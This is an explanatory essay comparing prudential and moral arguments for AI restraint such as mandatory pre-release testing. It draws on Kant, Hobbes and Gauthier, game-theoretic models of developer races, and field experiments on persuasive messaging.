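# Prudential and Moral Arguments for Accepting Limits on AI

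## Prudential and moral arguments for restraint

Arguments for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) appeal either to the interests of whoever would have to accept the limit or to what is right. Campaigners, officials and researchers disagree about which appeal works better, and with whom. One limit under discussion is mandatory safety testing, which would bar companies from releasing a new AI model until independent experts had tested it for dangerous abilities. No US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a proposal for such a law by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. California, New York and Illinois regulate the most powerful models, but their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

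A supporter of a testing law who was writing to the head of an AI company might put the case like this:

> A model that fails in public will cost your company far more than one that fails in a laboratory. Once people have downloaded it, you cannot recall it, and you will pay for lawsuits and emergency repairs while your customers leave. A testing law would let you find the fault while it is still cheap to fix, and your rivals would have to spend as many weeks testing as you do. The reason to support the law is that your company will be better off.

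Or like this:

A company that releases an untested model is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. Many of them will never use the product or profit from it, but they will still suffer if the model helps someone attack their hospital's computers. Nobody has the right to put strangers in that danger to save a few weeks. Companies should support a testing law because releasing an untested model would wrong these people, even if skipping the tests would make more money.

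Both letters ask for the same law but differ in their frame, which is the reason a message gives for a policy. The first letter makes a prudential argument, that restraint serves the interests of the actor asked to accept it. The second makes a moral argument, that restraint is right, or its absence wrong, whatever the actor gains or loses. The actor may be a company, a government or a private person. Restraint means accepting a constraint, which is any limit on building or using AI, from a voluntary commitment to a treaty.

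Prudential and moral arguments for restraint differ when the actor finds out that restraint would leave it worse off. The prudential argument then fails, while the moral argument still stands, though the audience may like it less.

These definitions classify arguments, not the motives of the people who make them. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including required evaluations before a model is deployed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request would look the same whether the company's leaders think such rules are right or are willing to accept testing only if their rivals must accept it too, an attitude known as conditional restraint.

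### Philosophical roots

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave the distinction its best-known form. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do given an end they have already chosen, since whoever wills the end must will the means. A categorical imperative applies to people because they have rational wills, whatever their ends. Kant thought that everyone wills their own happiness by natural necessity, so advice about how to be happy, which he called "counsels", comes close to applying to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, such advice still falls short of a command because happiness is vague and people define it for themselves.

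A borrower who does not intend to repay has both a prudential and a moral reason not to promise repayment. The prudential reason is that lenders will find out and stop lending. The moral reason, according to Kant, is that if everyone made false promises whenever they needed money, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower's plan depends on being believed. The borrower therefore cannot will that everyone act on the same policy, and must not act on it even when the lie would be advantageous. Kant also observed that good conduct is poor evidence of a good motive. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same fair price as anyone else may care about honesty or only about business.

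Other philosophers have tried to derive restraint from self-interest. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive without allies, and that anyone who reasons like the fool can stay in an alliance only through the other members' mistakes, which a sensible person does not count on. Betrayal is therefore unreasonable even when it happens to turn out well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, commentators disagree about whether Hobbes meant his laws of nature as precepts of prudence, divine commands or moral imperatives of some other sort.

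As a prudential argument, Hobbes's reply to the fool has limits. It covers only cases where the other side has already kept its part or where some power can enforce the agreement. Hobbes holds that promises do not bind when neither side has any assurance that the other will comply. The reply also assumes that the fool needs allies, but the fool is considering a prize so large that its winner could ignore everyone else's power. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect to win such a prize, and that whoever seizes a throne teaches others to do the same. This answer relies on a judgement about the odds, which a sufficiently confident actor will dispute.

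David Gauthier rebuilt the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked what use a theory of morals could be unless each individual's reason endorsed the duties in it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*). People gain from cooperating, but each does best by cheating while the others keep their word. Everyone therefore expects to be cheated and ends up worse off than necessary. Gauthier's solution is for people to become disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because such people can trust one another and benefit from cooperating.

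Gauthier changed the theory in 2013, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains. Instead of maximising their own payoffs, the parties now look for an outcome that cannot be improved for one party without making it worse for another. To compare outcomes, Gauthier divides each party's actual gain from cooperation by the most that party could have gained, then picks the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is largest. Gauthier did not mean this to add any motive beyond self-interest, but an executive who does maximise would have to accept a new idea of rationality before finding the argument persuasive. Self-interest can support a good deal of restraint, but how much depends on the payoffs, which in a race between developers can favour either restraint or racing ahead.

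### Borderline cases

National interest counts as prudential when the actor is a state. Hobbes thought that sovereigns stand towards one another as individuals would without a government, each judging its own safety. But whether an argument is prudential or moral can depend on who it is addressed to. "Testing protects Britain" gives the British government a prudential reason, but it is a moral appeal to a company in California to care about other people's safety, unless the company's fortunes depend on Britain's.

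People who agree to argue from national interest may still disagree about what that interest is. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, asked AI developers to open their models to independent testers before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). Metreweli warned that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons and that "released models cannot be recalled". The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that if Britain regulated alone, it could be cut off from technology developed overseas, including the technology it needs to deal with those dangers. Both were reasoning about Britain's security. Kant's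 remark about happiness applies here too, because the end is vague enough that prudence yields counsels, and the people who give them disagree.

Concern for reputation is also prudential, even though reputation comes from other people's moral judgements. Anyone who wants the benefits of cooperation has a selfish reason to be known for keeping the rules. A message about reputation can be classified by whether it would still apply if the act stayed secret. "Your customers will despise you" is prudential because it depends on the customers learning what happened, while "you would deserve it" is moral because it applies even if they never find out.

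Appeals to legal liability can likewise be moral or prudential. A "duty of care", the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, sounds moral, but "you will be sued if you breach it" is a warning about money. "Obey because it is the law" can be a moral argument. In practice, people obey the law both because they value order and because they want to avoid punishment, so a message about the law may persuade them for either reason.

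Concern for one's own children is harder to classify as prudential or moral. Hobbes assumed that people care strongly about those close to them and have limited benevolence towards everyone else. In Gauthier's original theory, the bargaining parties have no concern for others' welfare, and critics object that real people, who do have such concerns, would not keep a bargain made without them. The most workable rule is to classify a message by what it offers. "Your daughter will be safer" is prudential in a wide sense, since it promises parents something they already want. "Adults owe children a safe world" is moral. "Do it for our children" could be either, and two researchers could easily classify it differently and then report conflicting results.

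The risk of human extinction supports both the prudential and the moral argument, because extinction would harm the developer along with everyone else, but it carries very different weight in each. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody. The developer's own expected loss is a thousandth of a life, which some people would accept for a large enough fortune, much as they accept dangerous jobs. Across eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives, nearly all of them belonging to people who had no say. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, which weakens the prudential case further because a developer might expect to live through it in comfort. Since extinction messages appeal to both self-interest and morality, an experiment that finds them more persuasive than messages about jobs has not compared a moral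 appeal with a prudential one.

### Changing the argument and changing the incentive

Hobbes wanted a power that could threaten people with a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking their agreements, because he did not expect reasoning alone to make them comply. Unlike an argument, such a threat changes people's situation and not only their beliefs about it.

A liability law can make testing prudent for a company by changing its incentives, which a leaflet can only describe. Suppose skipping a test saves the company $50 million but carries a one-in-five chance of having to pay $100 million in damages. The expected cost of skipping is $20 million, so skipping is the prudent choice, and an accurate leaflet would not change that. If a liability law then raises the damages to $400 million, the expected cost rises to $80 million and testing becomes the prudent choice.

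Leaflets can still matter when people have their facts wrong. If the managers believe their chance of paying is one in fifty, they will put the expected cost under the new law at $8 million and keep skipping tests. Showing them the true odds would change their decision without changing the incentive. A prudential argument is therefore most useful when the audience has misjudged its own interest, and least useful when the audience has correctly judged that restraint would not benefit it.

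In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have strengthened some incentives for restraint and weakened others. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Passing any such law requires persuading legislators rather than companies, which makes it harder to tell whom past campaigns persuaded. If a company starts testing after a campaign that also produced a law, the campaign's message may have persuaded only the legislators.

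### How researchers measure persuasion

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports three survey experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 adults in the United States. Researchers randomly assigned participants to read different messages and then asked them questions. The messages opposed crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms, and came in moral, nonmoral and control versions. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the messages. However, "nonmoral" is a wider category than "prudential". For example, a message that a hiring algorithm does not work is nonmoral even if the reader has nothing to gain from its removal.

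A field experiment uses random assignment in ordinary life. A campaign group might email one letter to half its list and the other to the rest, then count how many people in each half phone their representative. Such a test is harder to arrange, and the people on the list may differ from the wider public, but it measures what people do when acting takes effort.

An attitude is an opinion that someone reports, such as support for a testing law on a scale from 0 to 100, while behaviour is what they do, such as writing a letter in support of the law. Reporting an opinion takes little effort, and many people who support a law will never write a letter for it, so a message can raise average support without producing any more letters. Survey experiments can also measure behaviour, as the studies of surveillance and hiring technology did, but a small choice made inside a survey is still different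 from a vote or a boardroom decision.

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average.) The usual symbol is *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

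A related measure, *g*, reduces *d* slightly because *d* tends to be too large in small samples. The correction is about 2 percent with 20 people in each group and hardly matters with hundreds.

Suppose people who read no message average 50 on the support scale, people who read one average 56, and the standard deviation is 25. The effect is 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the average person who read a message scores higher than about 59 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. The two distributions still overlap by about 90 percent, so one person's score is weak evidence of whether that person read a message.

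Comparing messages only with no message also may not show which message works better. If a moral letter has an effect of 0.24 compared with no letter and a prudential letter has an effect of 0.20, the difference is only 0.04, and only a very large study could distinguish that from chance.

### Four outcomes a persuader may want

A campaigner for a testing law may only want more people to think the law is a good idea. Surveys measure this kind of agreement well, and it can be enough when legislators are watching the polls. More often the campaigner needs action, such as a vote, a donation, a phone call or a company's decision to delay a release. A small group that acts may then be more useful than a large group that only agrees.

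The experiments on surveillance and hiring technology give a reason to measure willingness to compromise separately from agreement. Moral and nonmoral messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them less willing to compromise. This matters because laws usually pass in a weaker form than their supporters wanted. Supporters might have to accept tests for only the largest models, or a thirty-day review where the first draft had ninety. A campaign that needs a deal may have to weigh the lower willingness to compromise against whatever the moral message gains it elsewhere.

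The remaining outcome is lasting compliance. A company may promise to test its models and do so for a year, then stop when a rival pulls ahead and nobody is checking. A prudential reason for keeping the promise lapses once the incentives change, unless a law preserves them. A moral reason still applies, but convictions can weaken, and the people who hold them may leave the company. A survey taken minutes after people receive a message cannot show which kind of reason sustains compliance longer. Showing that requires years of follow-up or the records of campaigns that ended long ago.

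## Working out whether restraint serves the actor

A campaigner who plans to tell a developer that restraint is in its interest should first check whether that is true. A company with no rivals to consider can compare the cost of testing with the damages it would expect to pay. In a race, the answer also depends on what rivals do and on how much of the harm the company itself would suffer.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer that skips testing to release a model a month early keeps the extra sales, while most of the damage from a bad release would fall on strangers. If it considers only its own losses, it will take risks that it would refuse if it had to bear all the damage. But its own share of the damage may still be enough to deter it, which it can check by comparing that expected loss with the expected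 gain from releasing early.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers, Alder and Birch, are competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Each can either race or restrain itself, for instance by having every model tested before release. If both make the same choice, each can expect half the prize. If only one races, it can expect $90 billion and the other $10 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if both restrain themselves, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. A catastrophe costs each developer *L*, which covers only its own loss.

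Alder's expected payoffs are:

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder restrains** | 50 − 0.05*L* | 10 − 0.15*L* |
| **Alder races** | 90 − 0.15*L* | 50 − 0.20*L* |

If Birch restrains itself, racing gains Alder 40 of the prize but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.10*L*. Restraint therefore serves Alder's interest if *L* is above 400. If Birch races, racing again gains Alder 40 but adds only 5 points to the chance of catastrophe, because Birch has already created much of the danger. Restraint then serves Alder's interest only if *L* is above 800.

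When *L* is below 400, racing is the dominant choice for both Alder and Birch, meaning that each does better by racing whatever the other does. If *L* is 200, both race and expect 10 each, although they could have had 40 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant choice but both would be better off if neither made it.

When *L* is between 400 and 800, each developer does best by copying the other. Suppose *L* is 600. If Birch restrains itself, Alder expects 20 from restraint and 0 from racing. If Birch races, Alder expects to lose 80 by restraining itself and 70 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are each stable once both developers expect them.

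Restraint is the dominant choice when *L* is above 800. With *L* at 1,000, Alder is better off holding back even if Birch races, though only by 10.

### What an argument has to change

If Alder's loss is 200, no accurate description of its interests will make restraint prudent. Both developers would gain from mutual restraint, but Alder controls only its own choice, so the rules have to change. Racing gains Alder 20 if Birch holds back and 30 if Birch races, so a fine of 25 for racing would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of 35 would make restraint dominant. A law could also shrink the reward for winning. If a lone racer could expect only 65 of the prize and the other developer got 35, the thresholds would fall from 400 and 800 to 150 and 300. A prudential argument can still persuade Alder to support such a law, because Alder expects 40 instead of 10 under a rule that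 binds both developers.

When *L* is between 400 and 800, Alder's best choice depends on how much it trusts Birch. Let *q* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch restraining itself. Restraint is the better bet for Alder if *q* is greater than 800/*L* − 1. This means *q* must exceed one in three when *L* is 600, and 60 percent when *L* is 500. Evidence about Birch, such as inspection results, may therefore persuade Alder more than another warning about catastrophe would. The warning can also help, because a higher estimate of *L* reduces the trust required.

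More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently but may learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be reckless and will never stop. When suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

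A developer that keeps racing when its true loss is above 800 is making a mistake, and correcting such a mistake is the easiest use of a prudential argument. Alder's managers may have put *L* at 300 because they counted lawsuits and forgot that a government might close the industry after a catastrophe. They may also have underestimated how much their racing adds to the danger.

It is hard to tell from public statements which of these situations a developer is in. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it, and he answered "I think so." A developer with a loss of either 200 or 600 could sincerely give that answer, since both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would be more revealing to ask whether the company would stay paused after its rivals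 had stopped, even though restarting would win it most of the prize.

### Adding moral concern

Suppose a catastrophe would cause losses of 200 for Alder and 10,000 for everyone else. Let *w* be the weight Alder gives to others' losses, where 0 means it ignores them and 1 means it counts them as much as its own. Alder then acts as if its loss were 200 + 10,000*w*, which reaches 400 when *w* is 0.02 and 800 when *w* is 0.06.

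These weights are small because the harm to others is so large. Racing stops being dominant for someone who cares about a stranger's loss only a fiftieth as much as about their own. A moral argument may therefore change a fairly selfish person's decision when no honest prudential argument would. A liability law that made Alder pay 2 percent of the harm to others would have the same effect, as long as Alder could afford it.

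But raising *w* in only one developer may achieve little. If Birch still cares only about its own loss of 200, it will race whatever Alder does. If Alder's weight is 0.04, it will expect this and race too, so persuading Alder will not have changed what it does. With a weight above 0.06, Alder will hold back alone, but the chance of catastrophe will fall only from 20 to 15 percent, and Birch can expect 90 percent of the prize. Persuading both developers to adopt a weight of 0.04 could lower the chance to 5 percent, though each would still need to trust the other to hold back.

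The weight *w* describes how much Alder cares, which may be less than Alder should. A *w* of zero does not make it acceptable for a developer to release a dangerous model.

### Published models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

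When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety. Enmity here is relative to how bad a disaster would be, so teams that came to see the gap between success and disaster as twice as large would behave in exactly the same way.

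Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can be dangerous. If the two teams with *e* and *μ* at 1 learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes less care over safety to stay ahead. Alder and Birch each need to know whether the other is keeping to its restraint, not how capable it is. An inspection that confirmed this without revealing who was ahead would avoid the problem.

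Later models disagree about whether one side's restraint still reduces the danger when the other side races. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, assume that it does not. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other *B*, and a country that holds back alone has a chance *x* of being first. Acceleration is dominant if

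(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise the countries are in an assurance game. If the winner takes a prize of 100 and a lone restrainer has a 10 percent chance, the left side is 40, the same advantage that racing gives Alder. But when the other country accelerates, *c* is due either way. However large it is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do so too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses mathematics similar to RAND's, although their titles seem to contradict each other. If nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), nothing happens. If somebody does, the outcome depends on whether the winner's system is under control. An agreement to hold back becomes stable when the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the benefit of winning and *D* is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad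 as winning is good, any chance above 10 percent is enough. The main disagreement is therefore about the numbers, and an ambitious leader might assume a lower ratio than nine to one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) reaches the most pessimistic result. It models a race already under way in which coming second is worth almost nothing and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. When a player compares deploying first with letting the rival do so, the harm from catastrophe cancels out. The players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Alder would be in the same position if the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent whether or not it joined Birch in racing. A developer who believes its restraint would not change the risk has no prudential reason to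 hold back, and vivid descriptions of the catastrophe will not provide one. Tan proposes holding the developer that deploys liable and requiring the prize to be shared.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses might still win, so pausing reduces the risk even if its rival races. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, their formulas make racing the better choice whatever the rival does until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does at about 8.9 times. If losing safely is worth 30 percent of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are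 unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

These results depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. Those researchers were forecasting how AI will turn out, not how much danger racing adds. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely.

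*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Danger begins when the most advanced model gets ahead of safety research. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high risk, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, so a campaigner might ask for research funding as well as rules. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier if the firms gave any weight to society's losses, just as a positive *w* makes restraint easier for Alder.

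Other researchers dispute the assumption that racing is worth so much. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the technology. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. The table for Alder and Birch treats their choices as independent, so it leaves out this effect. If Alder's restraint makes Birch's more likely, restraint is worth more than the table suggests.

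### Where the calculation can mislead

People disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, but the thresholds depend only on how much racing adds to it. If every probability in the example were 30 points higher, AI would be far more dangerous, but the thresholds would still be 400 and 800. If racing alone added one point instead of ten, the lower threshold would rise to 4,000. A campaigner for a testing law therefore needs evidence that testing reduces the danger, not just that AI is dangerous. When estimates conflict, it helps to repeat the calculation with each one. If restraint serves the actor under all of them, the campaigner doesn't need to resolve the dispute.

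The example also assumes that shared restraint doesn't reduce the total prize. If restraint delayed products enough to shrink the prize from 100 to 80, the lower threshold would rise to 500, and developers with losses below about 67 would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure. Two safe players each expect a total payoff of 59, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safety is better for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent.

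Additional rivals make trust harder to establish. If Alder faced four rivals and thought each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 percent. More rivals can also strengthen the incentive to race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. But more competition does not always mean more haste. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments.

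Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Without the rule, the chance is 53 percent with two companies racing and 81 percent with four. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than the common rule.

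Gan also separates the effect of the prize from that of the externality. If speed no longer helped a company win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If speed still helped but each company counted all the danger its research added to the industry, the chance would fall only to 33 percent. This suggests that changing the reward for winning may reduce the risk more than making companies account for all the danger they create. But the 75 percent is an input to the model, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The results therefore apply to one assumed scenario and are not a forecast.

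The people who make decisions for a company or country may not share its interests, so a prudential argument should be checked against the decision-makers' own interests. Suppose Alder would lose 500 in a catastrophe, but its chief executive receives a tenth of any gain and bears a fiftieth of any loss. Racing while Birch holds back brings the executive an expected gain of 4 and an expected loss of 1, although it makes the company worse off. Roussel and colleagues give a political example, in which a governing party that faces an election every four years neglects the country's long-term interest. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The mismatch can also favour restraint, since an executive could die in a catastrophe that would be only a financial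 loss to the company.

Finally, some people refuse to weigh strangers' lives against a prize at all, and no value of *w* describes them. If the prize doubled to 200, the thresholds would double to 800 and 1,600. An Alder with a weight of 0.07, which previously restrained itself unconditionally, would now do so only if it trusted Birch. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to a deadly risk without their consent would not change their mind because the prize was larger. They may also reject the campaigner's testing law as too weak and demand that development stop, because mutual restraint still carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

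## What experiments show about choosing an appeal

A sound prudential argument can fail to persuade anyone, and moral arguments sometimes get people to act against their own interest. Researchers have tested both kinds of appeal in field experiments on tyre checks, charitable gifts, credit-card debts and taxes. The requests ranged from picking up a free coupon to paying about 15 percent of a month's income. Appeals to material self-interest worked best where people had the most to lose.

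### When little is at stake

Properly inflated tyres save fuel, so a campaigner can truthfully tell drivers that a tyre check will save them money or reduce pollution. Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, tested both appeals at a petrol station in Blacksburg, Virginia. For four hours on each of 22 days, they put up signs by the pumps offering coupons for a free tyre check nearby. One version asked drivers whether they cared about the environment, another about their finances, and a third about their safety. A neutral version just offered the check.

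Drivers took 11 coupons when the sign mentioned the environment, 7 when it was neutral, 5 when it mentioned safety and none when it mentioned money. The researchers estimated that the environmental sign persuaded 8.7 percent of the drivers who noticed it. With only 23 coupons taken in all, they could show that the money sign did worse than the environmental and neutral ones, but the other differences could have been chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mentioning money can put people off than that mentioning the environment attracts them. The signs also had different pictures, and the one on the money sign, a stack of burning dollar bills, may have put some drivers off by itself.

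Two questionnaires suggest why money might be a poor reason. In one, 98 customers of a Dutch car insurer imagined seeing either the environmental or the money appeal. Those who read the environmental one expected to feel slightly better about complying than those who read the money one (5.66 versus 5.15 on a seven-point scale), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference does not seem to arise because customers cared less about the money, since they rated a 1.5 percent saving on fuel as slightly more worthwhile than a 1.5 percent cut in emissions. In the other questionnaire, 51 students compared the two appeals directly and preferred the environmental one, especially after a task designed to make them think about themselves.

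Bolderdijk and colleagues conclude that people would rather see themselves as "green" than "greedy". They add that a money appeal may work better when the savings are large and people don't already know about them, as with home insulation.

In Alaska, an appeal to people's own benefit did better than an appeal to other people's, though the benefit it offered was a pleasant feeling. The state pays its residents a yearly share of its oil fund's earnings, which was $1,884 each in 2014, and anyone who applies online can give part of it to charity. In *An Experimental Test of Fundraising Appeals Targeting Donor and Recipient Benefits*, List, Murphy and colleagues (2021) tested two postcards and analysed the gifts of about 540,000 online applicants. One postcard read "Warm your heart" and the other read "Make Alaska better for everyone". A control group received no postcard.

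People who were sent the "Warm your heart" card were 6.6 percent more likely to give than the control group, and they gave 23 percent more on average. Only about 4.4 percent of the control group gave anything, so the higher rate of giving amounts to roughly three extra donors per thousand people. The card about making Alaska better had no significant effect on the average donation.

The evidence that the better card raised donations is stronger than the evidence that it beat the other card. In the working paper, *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money* (2019), which gave slightly lower figures, both cards made people more likely to give, by about the same amount. Including people who gave nothing, the "Warm your heart" card raised the average donation by 93 cents and the other card raised it by 37 cents. The 56-cent difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.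 Privacy law also forced the researchers to assign cards by postcode rather than by person, and 268 postcodes provide far less information than 540,000 separately assigned people would have.

"Warm your heart" is a prudential argument in the sense that it offers the giver a good feeling. But people get that feeling only if they think they have done good, so the Alaskan card and the environmental sign may both have appealed to people's wish to think well of themselves. Telling an AI executive "you will be proud that you tested this model" resembles the Alaskan card, but the Alaskan results don't show how well it would work to say that testing will save the company money on lawsuits.

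### When compliance is costly

In *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment* (2019), Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues worked with a large Islamic bank in Indonesia whose customers had more to lose. They texted customers who were a week late with their minimum payment, which was about 15 percent of monthly income for a typical customer. Those who still had not paid two days later would lose the use of their card and go on a credit register, which generally prevents people from borrowing from banks for at least two years.

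The main moral message quoted the Prophet Muhammad as saying that not repaying a debt when one is able to is an injustice. In the control group, 66 percent of customers missed the deadline. The moral message reduced that share by 4.4 percentage points.

Other messages helped to show why the moral message worked. A second plain reminder had no significant effect, and neither did a religious quotation unrelated to debt. The moral message worked about as well when it did not mention the Prophet and when the researchers replaced its Arabic-derived word for injustice with an everyday Indonesian one. It also worked about as well when the bank sent it to the same people a second time, so novelty does not explain the result. The customers seem to have responded to the moral claim itself.

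But the bank's customers responded more to a warning that late payment would damage their credit record than to the moral message. In the months when the bank sent both messages, the warning reduced missed payments by 9.8 points and the moral message by 6.0. The difference was barely statistically significant. A small follow-up survey suggested that the warning made people take the consequences more seriously rather than teaching them how the credit register worked. A prudential argument can evidently work without telling people anything new, if the loss it describes is real and they have given it too little thought.

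The bank also offered some customers a rebate of half their minimum payment if they paid on time. The offer had no significant effect, but only 336 people received it, too few to show whether the rebate worked less well than the moral message. Both the moral message and the credit warning had more effect on customers whose debts were small relative to their incomes. People who cannot afford to comply may not respond to either appeal, and the same may be true of a start-up that would go bankrupt if it delayed a release.

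Trials of tax letters are the closest thing to a large test of compliance with a constraint, since the letters ask people to give up money under a rule that also binds others. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines the results of randomised trials from around the world. Some tax authorities sent plain reminders. Others appealed to morality; one letter told residents of Trimbach, Switzerland, that their community would suffer if taxpayers did not contribute their share. Still others warned of audits, fines or legal action.

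On average, 25 percent of the taxpayers who received no letter complied. The figure is low because more than half of the results concern people who had already missed a deadline. The letters raised it as follows:

| Letter | Share of taxpayers who complied |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Plain reminder | 27.7% |
| Reminder with a moral or other non-threatening message | 29.1% |
| Reminder with a threat of audits or penalties | 30.9% |

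Moral content added 1.4 points to the effect of a reminder, and a threat added 3.2. Threats also did better than moral appeals, by 2.4 points, when Antinyan and Asatryan compared letters within the same trials.

These averages combine different kinds of letters. The non-threatening ones include statements that most people pay on time, descriptions of the services that taxes fund, and instructions for filing a return. Direct appeals to fairness or duty account for only 16 of the 270 estimates in the main sample. They did worse than threats and no better than the letters about public services or other people's behaviour. Letters that contained both a threat and a moral appeal counted as threats, so moral language may explain part of the threats' success.

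The estimate for moral letters has also changed with more evidence. The 2020 version of the paper, which covered 45 trials, found them ineffective on average. The later version found signs that researchers selectively report positive and statistically significant results, so the true effects of all the letters may be smaller than those in the table.

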